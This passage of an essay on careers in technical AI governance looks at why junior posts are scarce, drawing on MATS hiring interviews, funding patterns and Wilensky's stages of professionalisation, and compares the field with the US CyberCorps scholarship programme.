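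These views come from a few people who chose to comment online, none of whom describes a background in chips, security or machine learning. An engineer with 20 years of experience in secure hardware has a much rarer skill, and could also apply to the consulting and security firms moving into AI audits. Those firms are used to hiring experienced people and have little reason to expect them to work unpaid first.

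## Why career pipelines are still immature

A career pipeline is a sequence of recognised steps that takes people from training through junior posts to senior ones. Technical AI governance has courses, fellowships, grants and jobs, but finishing one step does not reliably lead to the next. Employers say they can't find suitable candidates, even though people who have completed one or two fellowships report being unable to get hired.

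### What a mature pipeline has

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky examined the history of 18 occupations and found that the established professions had typically gone through the same steps. People start doing the work full time, then set up training schools and a professional association, and licensing laws and a code of ethics follow. Researchers still use this sequence. *Can Professionalization Alleviate Job Burnout in Construction Workers in China?* applies it to builders and treats professionalisation as a sign that an industry has matured.

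A profession can have all of these things and still train far more people than it employs. A mature pipeline therefore also needs a steady supply of paid, supervised junior jobs, enough that most people who complete the recognised training can expect one within about a year.

Wilensky did not expect many occupations to reach the last stages. Looking back on his paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, he saw "profound limits" to how many could win the exclusive control over their work that doctors and lawyers have (Wilensky, 1980). His stages are a useful checklist, but a field can offer good careers without completing all of them.

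### How technical AI governance compares

| Requirement | Position in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Probably a few hundred people | Yes |
| Training schools | Short courses and roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, but no standard qualification | Partly |
| Professional association | Workshops, but apparently no membership body for the field | No |
| Licensing | A Californian register of AI auditors due by January 2029 | Barely |
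| Code of ethics | Terms in individual contracts, and general codes for computing | No |
| Steady junior posts | Few and irregular | No |

The field has clearly passed the first stage, but its training is harder to judge. Law firms know roughly what someone with a law degree has studied, but two people who have completed fellowships in technical governance may have no training in common. One might have spent three months on export controls and the other on testing AI models for dangerous biological capabilities.

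The stages are also happening in an unusual order. California and Illinois have passed laws about who may audit AI companies before the people who do this work have formed an association. Wilensky attributed departures from the usual sequence to struggles over power and status, and one is evident here between accountants and specialists in AI evaluations. Accountants have professional bodies that can tell a legislature what makes an auditor competent, whereas the specialists can only write in as individuals or through their employers.

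A new field can borrow a code of ethics for a while. *Using Ethical Reasoning to Amplify the Reach and Resonance of Professional Codes* proposes that people who work with very large data sets use the codes of the Association for Computing Machinery and the American Statistical Association. The National Research Council's *Approaches to Professionalization* lists similar codes for software engineers and security specialists. None of these codes was written for an evaluator who works inside an AI company and may want a job there later. Wilensky's survey of 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggests why this gap matters, since it found that an orientation towards clients weakened professional norms and colleagues' control over each other. Auditors whose clients are AI developers may face the same pressure.

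### What 23 interviews found

The most detailed account of why junior posts are scarce comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, funders and government. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Most of the interviews concerned technical AI safety rather than governance.

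The explanation that came out of the interviews runs like this:

1. AI safety has grown quickly, so few people have the experience to supervise others.
2. Each of them can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance falls, even if there is money to hire more.
3. Employers therefore choose people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away.
4. Because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision, employers want to have worked with the candidate or to hear a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. They learn more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications.
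5. Newcomers without such a reference stay outside, where they can't get the supervised experience that would earn them one.

The estimated workforce in AI safety as a whole nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so at most 36% of those working in 2025 could have had three years' experience in the field, even if nobody had left. Some of the rest were senior people from other fields, but they still had to learn AI safety.

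A shortage of senior people can sustain itself by limiting how many juniors the field can train. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 people can supervise, each takes two juniors, and a junior needs two years of guidance. The field then has 100 junior places, of which 50 come free each year. If half of the juniors later become supervisors, the numbers of supervisors and places both double in two years. But if employers stop taking juniors because they are short of supervisors, the field will still have only 50 supervisors two years later.

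Each employer also has a reason to prefer people trained elsewhere, since an organisation that spends two years training a junior may lose that person to an AI company that pays far more. The interviews did not test whether this affects hiring, but if it does, it would make the shortage worse.

A shortage of supervisors is not the only barrier to entry. Some larger organisations had people who could have managed more staff, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. When AI companies need people to build safety measures into their products, they mostly choose their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. An outsider with a good fellowship project would struggle to get one of these jobs even if supervisors were plentiful.

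### What governance employers lacked

For governance roles, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what a regulator can do. The interviewees thought people could learn only part of this by reading. They also wanted candidates who could build relationships with opponents, accept partial wins and keep going through frustrating procedures.

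MATS Research recommends placing newcomers directly in policy processes, for example in a congressional office or government agency, and considers this far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. This seems right for people who want to advise officials, but less clearly right for a cryptographer designing a verification device, who might gain more from a year with hardware engineers. The study included too few governance interviews to show how many employers need each kind of worker.

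It also recommends that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. An employer who has never met the mentor could then make some use of the reference. But mentors would have to be willing to give low marks. In the MATS data described earlier, mentors' scores bunched so closely at the high end that an employer would learn little from them. Asking mentors to rank their fellows against each other, or to describe one thing each did badly, might work better.

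MATS has an interest in the conclusion that employers want references from fellowships, because it asks donors to fund a fellowship that provides them. The write-up ends with an invitation to donate and thanks three funders, including Coefficient Giving, for supporting MATS. Still, the account of supervision fits the growth figures and is unflattering to fellowships. Employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision.

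### Whether AI tools raise the bar for juniors

Some interviewees at AI companies said AI tools had completely changed how their teams worked within three years. Experienced engineers got more from the tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and somebody then had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

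This combines an observation about how people use the tools with a forecast about hiring. The observation is plausible and applies to governance too. A junior evaluator can now produce a working test of a model in an afternoon, but may not notice that the test measures whether the model recognises a famous question. Supervisors, who are already scarce, have to check these tests, so faster juniors can create more work for them.

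There is little newer evidence on the forecast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, from spring 2026, also predicts that demand for juniors will fall, but it cites the MATS interviews and research by BlueDot, so it adds little independent support. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 hiring study had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

Graduate unemployment figures don't show whether AI has replaced junior work either. Black Engineer's *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent* (2026) gives US graduate unemployment rates for ten engineering and computing subjects, with the highest, 7%, in computer science and computer engineering. But the figures are for 2024, before the interviews, and many things other than AI affect them. The job advertisements examined earlier mostly ask for experience, which would be expected whether AI had replaced junior work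 or employers lacked supervisors.

AI coding tools have improved a good deal since late 2025, which could make employers either more or less willing to hire juniors. If the tools can check code as well as write it, juniors may need less correction from seniors. If they can also run whole experiments, employers may have no reason to hire juniors for that work. Work such as inspecting a data centre or negotiating access to a company's records will probably change more slowly, because the other side has to trust the person doing it.

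AI has already made newcomers harder to assess. Recruiters have described applicants whose CVs matched the job advertisement perfectly but who could not talk about the experience they had listed. When anyone can submit a polished application, a reference from a known colleague becomes more valuable, which puts people without one at a disadvantage.

### Programmes built for researchers

Chris Clay, who traced fellows through LinkedIn, has argued that the field's training programmes mostly select and produce researchers, although other skills are scarcer. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. People who might have been excellent managers or advocates either fail to get in or become researchers because that is the visible route. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* similarly estimates around 2,000 research fellows in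 2026 and about 300 others.

One experienced recruiter said they would choose a researcher who had moved into management over a manager with a business degree. They had taught technical people to manage, but could not teach a manager enough of the subject to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff who all dropped out.

For technical governance, Clay's argument explains only part of the problem. Most of the jobs involve research or engineering, so programmes for researchers are reasonable preparation. But the field also needs people to manage researchers, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, these managers are particularly hard to find. They don't have to be great researchers. If fellowships produced more research managers, more supervision would be available, so this explanation strengthens the one from the interviews.

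### Few grantmakers and one large funder

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that between 30 and 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 grantmakers distributed $300 million a year, each would have to place about $6.7 million on average. Someone who made only grants of $63,000, the average size of BlueDot's transition grants, would have to approve about two every week and read many more applications. Grantmakers with that workload have reason to prefer a few large grants to established organisations over many small ones to newcomers.

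Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. According to the review, it also avoids whole groups of projects because of how it has to position itself. Organisations working on those projects may be unable to pay junior staff, however good their work is. Funded organisations may also hesitate to offer permanent posts that one funder's decision could end.

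Grantmaking has been expanding. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. But MATS Research describes employers who have funding and nobody to supervise a new hire, and extra money would do little for them. Funding therefore seems to matter most for how many organisations there are, while supervision seems to matter most for how many newcomers each can take.

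Some people have also questioned whether grantmakers in AI governance have enough direct advocacy experience to judge the projects they fund. A grantmaker who had entered the job early in their career answered that such experience is less useful than it sounds, because policy results are slow and hard to trace, so even advocates don't learn which of their actions worked. This view is in tension with employers' demand for government experience, but they could both be right, since a year in a ministry can teach someone how to get a proposal to an official without teaching them whether it would reduce risk.

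### Knowledge that only practice teaches

Wilensky thought that long training rests on both explicit knowledge from books and intuitive understanding from supervised practice. Technical governance needs a good deal of this intuitive understanding. An evaluator learns to sense when a result is too clean, and an adviser learns which objections from a ministry are real. If nobody can write this down, the field can't simply teach it in an online course.

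Governance lacks a mature career pipeline because it has too few places where people can practise. The need for practice doesn't by itself explain the gap, since medicine also depends on practical knowledge and hospitals provide it by giving new doctors supervised jobs. In the United States, government has recently offered fewer places to practise. In 2025, 116,912 people joined the federal workforce, about 56% fewer than the year before, while 348,219 left, according to Black Engineer. About 7% of federal staff are under 30, compared with 22% of workers elsewhere.

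The federal government has begun to recruit young people again. In March 2026 it launched an Early Career Talent Network, and its Tech Force programme offers engineers two-year placements with training from technology companies. Neither is designed for AI governance, but an engineer who spent two years at a federal department would fill the gap that employers described to MATS.

Security checks delay candidates even after they have been selected. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Someone whose three-month fellowship stipend is ending may not be able to wait for clearance.

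### Questions that keep changing

A training school needs a syllabus that will still be useful when its students graduate. The 2022 list of work underplayed model evaluations, which are now a large part of technical governance. A university that takes two years to approve a degree could therefore easily design it around the wrong problems.

Wilensky argued that a profession's knowledge must be neither so vague that outsiders feel they already know it nor so narrow that someone can reduce it to a set of instructions. Technical governance has some of both. Plenty of people can say that powerful models need oversight, and the chip calculation described earlier takes one multiplication. Some work falls between these extremes and requires real expertise, such as judging whether a verification method would survive a determined cheat, but only a handful of people practise it and they have not agreed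 on how to teach it.

Change in the field is a weaker obstacle than it looks because much of what people need to know stays the same. Statistics, cryptography, chip design and administrative law will still be useful if interest moves from computing thresholds to something else. A course could teach these subjects first and leave current questions to a placement at the end. Information security would suit this kind of course. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the jobs at leading AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills. Yet very few programmes train people for AI security.

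### Hundreds of applicants and an unfilled post

One employer told interviewers that it had received 670 applications for a single job. Other organisations also attract hundreds of applicants but still leave posts empty for months. 80,000 Hours explains that only a small fraction of applicants usually have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The second-best candidate may be much weaker than the best, so an employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody.

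A field can have too few qualified candidates even when its jobs attract many applicants. Suppose that ten organisations each advertise one post and receive 400 applications, but only eight people meet the requirements, and those eight apply for every post. Each organisation sees eight good candidates and makes an offer, but only eight of the ten posts can be filled. An outside observer would see 4,000 applications for ten jobs and could miss the shortage.

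People also apply in large numbers for different positions from the ones employers struggle to fill. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. The number of fellowship applicants did not indicate how hard that job was to fill.

Some employers may also be too cautious in hiring. One said it routinely saw at least 20 applicants in a round who appeared ready to advance, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of candidates. A senior professional described an eight-stage selection process that took eight months for a post managing a small team. But another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, so some of those 20 might have failed too. Most of these examples concern operations and management, and technical posts could be different.

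Whether caution in hiring is sensible depends on how much harm a bad hire does. Suppose a good hire adds one unit of value in a year and an empty post adds nothing. If a bad hire does half a unit of harm, an employer should take anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being good. If a bad hire also takes up a supervisor's time and the harm rises to two units, the chance has to exceed two in three. These figures are made up, but they show how a shortage of supervisors could lead a reasonable employer to leave a post empty. An employer that has enough supervisors and still waits for a near-certainty probably loses more by leaving the post empty than it gains by avoiding bad hires.

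Most claims of a shortage come from organisations that train newcomers (MATS and BlueDot), advise them (80,000 Hours) or fund them (Coefficient Giving). These organisations talk to employers constantly, so they are well placed to know, but each has more reason to exist if talent is scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review by someone who had been around the field for four months, acknowledges relying on a few sources, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. It describes public information on hiring needs at governance organisations as "close to zero".

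Employers' records would provide better evidence. If employers published how long posts stay open, how many offers candidates decline and whether pay is rising, outsiders could distinguish a shortage of qualified people from a shortage of supervision or money. When qualified people are scarce, candidates should decline more offers and pay should rise, whereas employers short of supervisors should be turning away good candidates.

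### How American cybersecurity built a route

The United States had a similar problem with cybersecurity in the 1990s and chose to fund a formal route into the field. *Cybersecurity Workforce*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the CyberCorps scholarships to 2000. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the programme with two other federal bodies. According to FEDweek, students receive support for up to three years and must then work in a government cybersecurity job for the same length of time.

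NSF's Scholarship for Service (SFS) programme had 31 students in its first group, in 2001. Twenty years later, NSF counted 1,076 students on scholarships and 3,842 graduates, an average of about 190 graduates a year. NSF's *SFS biennial reports* now puts the total at more than 5,300. By the time GAO reviewed the programme, SFS had awarded about $621 million to more than 4,707 people, or roughly $132,000 each. At that rate, BlueDot's $5.3 million in transition grants would pay for about 40 scholarships.

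| | CyberCorps | Technical AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The federal government | Mostly philanthropists |
| Usual length of support | Up to three years | About three months |
| What follows | A required government job | An open job search |
| Size | 31 students in 2001, 1,076 in 2021 | No reliable count |

CyberCorps was able to award scholarships before cybersecurity was a mature profession. In 2013, more than a decade after the scholarships began, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that cybersecurity was too broad and diverse to treat as one occupation. According to *Cybersecurity not ready for professionalization*, the committee considered the field too young for professional standards. Security Magazine reports that the committee thought digital forensics might be ready, because the skills it requires were relatively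 stable. Professional recognition is still patchy. ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* describes a British scheme covering specialisms such as incident response and security audit, and finds equivalents only in Ghana and Singapore.

A field can create training and entry-level posts long before it agrees on licences. Under CyberCorps, a large employer that needed staff paid for their training in advance. The European Commission or the AI Security Institute could do something similar on a small scale by funding 20 master's students and guaranteeing each a supervised post. Governments can also create demand for a qualification by requiring it of their own staff, as the US Defense Department did with the CISSP security certificate.

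### When the formal route failed

The job guarantee depended on employers keeping their offers. Starting in February 2025, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services canceled job offers to CyberCorps students, Defense One (2025) reported. Graduates who do not find an approved job within 18 months have to repay the scholarship as a loan, even if the government cut the job they were offered. According to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*, the federal personnel office planned to postpone the deadline for large numbers of graduates.

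Security clearances were a problem from the start. An early official review found that 30 of the first 55 graduates had full-time posts by August 2003, while 17 were waiting for clearances. Many years later, in a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the academics who run the programme at universities still recommended that the government address clearance delays and uncertain hiring. GAO had also criticised NSF for lacking a proper process to identify and reduce the programme's risks.

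Entry can still be competitive where a formal route exists. The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). It planned to offer more places over the following weeks, but it would have to add a very large number to change most applicants' chances.

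Changing a federal scholarship programme is slow. A law passed in 2022 required NSF to report on the case for an AI version of its Scholarship for Service programme. NSF published the first call for proposals in February 2026, according to its *2025 SFS Biennial Report*. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026) reported that the first awards went to 14 universities that July. Students will learn to use AI for cyber defence and to design AI systems that resist attack, then work for a federal, state or local government body. Some could protect model weights or test models, but most of the first graduates probably won't start work before 2028.

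Government agencies also had thousands of computer systems to defend, so CyberCorps graduates had plenty of work to do if agencies were allowed to hire them. Technical AI governance might struggle to place 190 graduates a year. A programme half that size would cost about $12.5 million a year at the CyberCorps average, and would still fill a large share of the field's junior posts.

### The case for staying informal

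The National Research Council's *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* gives reasons for not professionalising cybersecurity that also apply to technical AI governance. It warns that training focused too narrowly on technical skills may discourage people whose other knowledge the work needs. Technical governance depends on chip designers, cryptographers, social scientists and lawyers, and no single licence would suit them all. Without a licensing requirement, an engineer can publish a flaw in a proposed verification device and hear from an employer the next month, when a licensing body might still be deciding whether to include verification in its exam.

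Formal standards can also protect the people who already meet them. If the first group of evaluators wrote the entry rules, they might require training like their own, and anyone with a better method from another field would have to retrain. That would be a serious drawback while nobody knows which methods will work, even if the standards made careers more orderly.

An informal field still has entry requirements, but outsiders find them harder to see. When employers rely on references from people they know, they favor applicants who could afford a fellowship in London or Berkeley, or months of unpaid work. An engineer in Nairobi could prepare for a published exam without knowing anyone in the field. Employers also duplicate effort, because each tests the same applicants from scratch without learning from the others' results.

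Employers could fix some of this without licensing anyone. The former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States used one assessment of writing, analysis and communication that every federal agency recognised, and those who passed got two years of paid work to prove themselves. A handful of evaluators and think tanks could share a work test in the same way. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests smaller changes, such as letting people who narrowly miss a place at one programme go straight to the interview stage at another. Applicants would have to agree to share their results, and they should be able to retake a common test, since one poor performance would count against them with every employer that used it.
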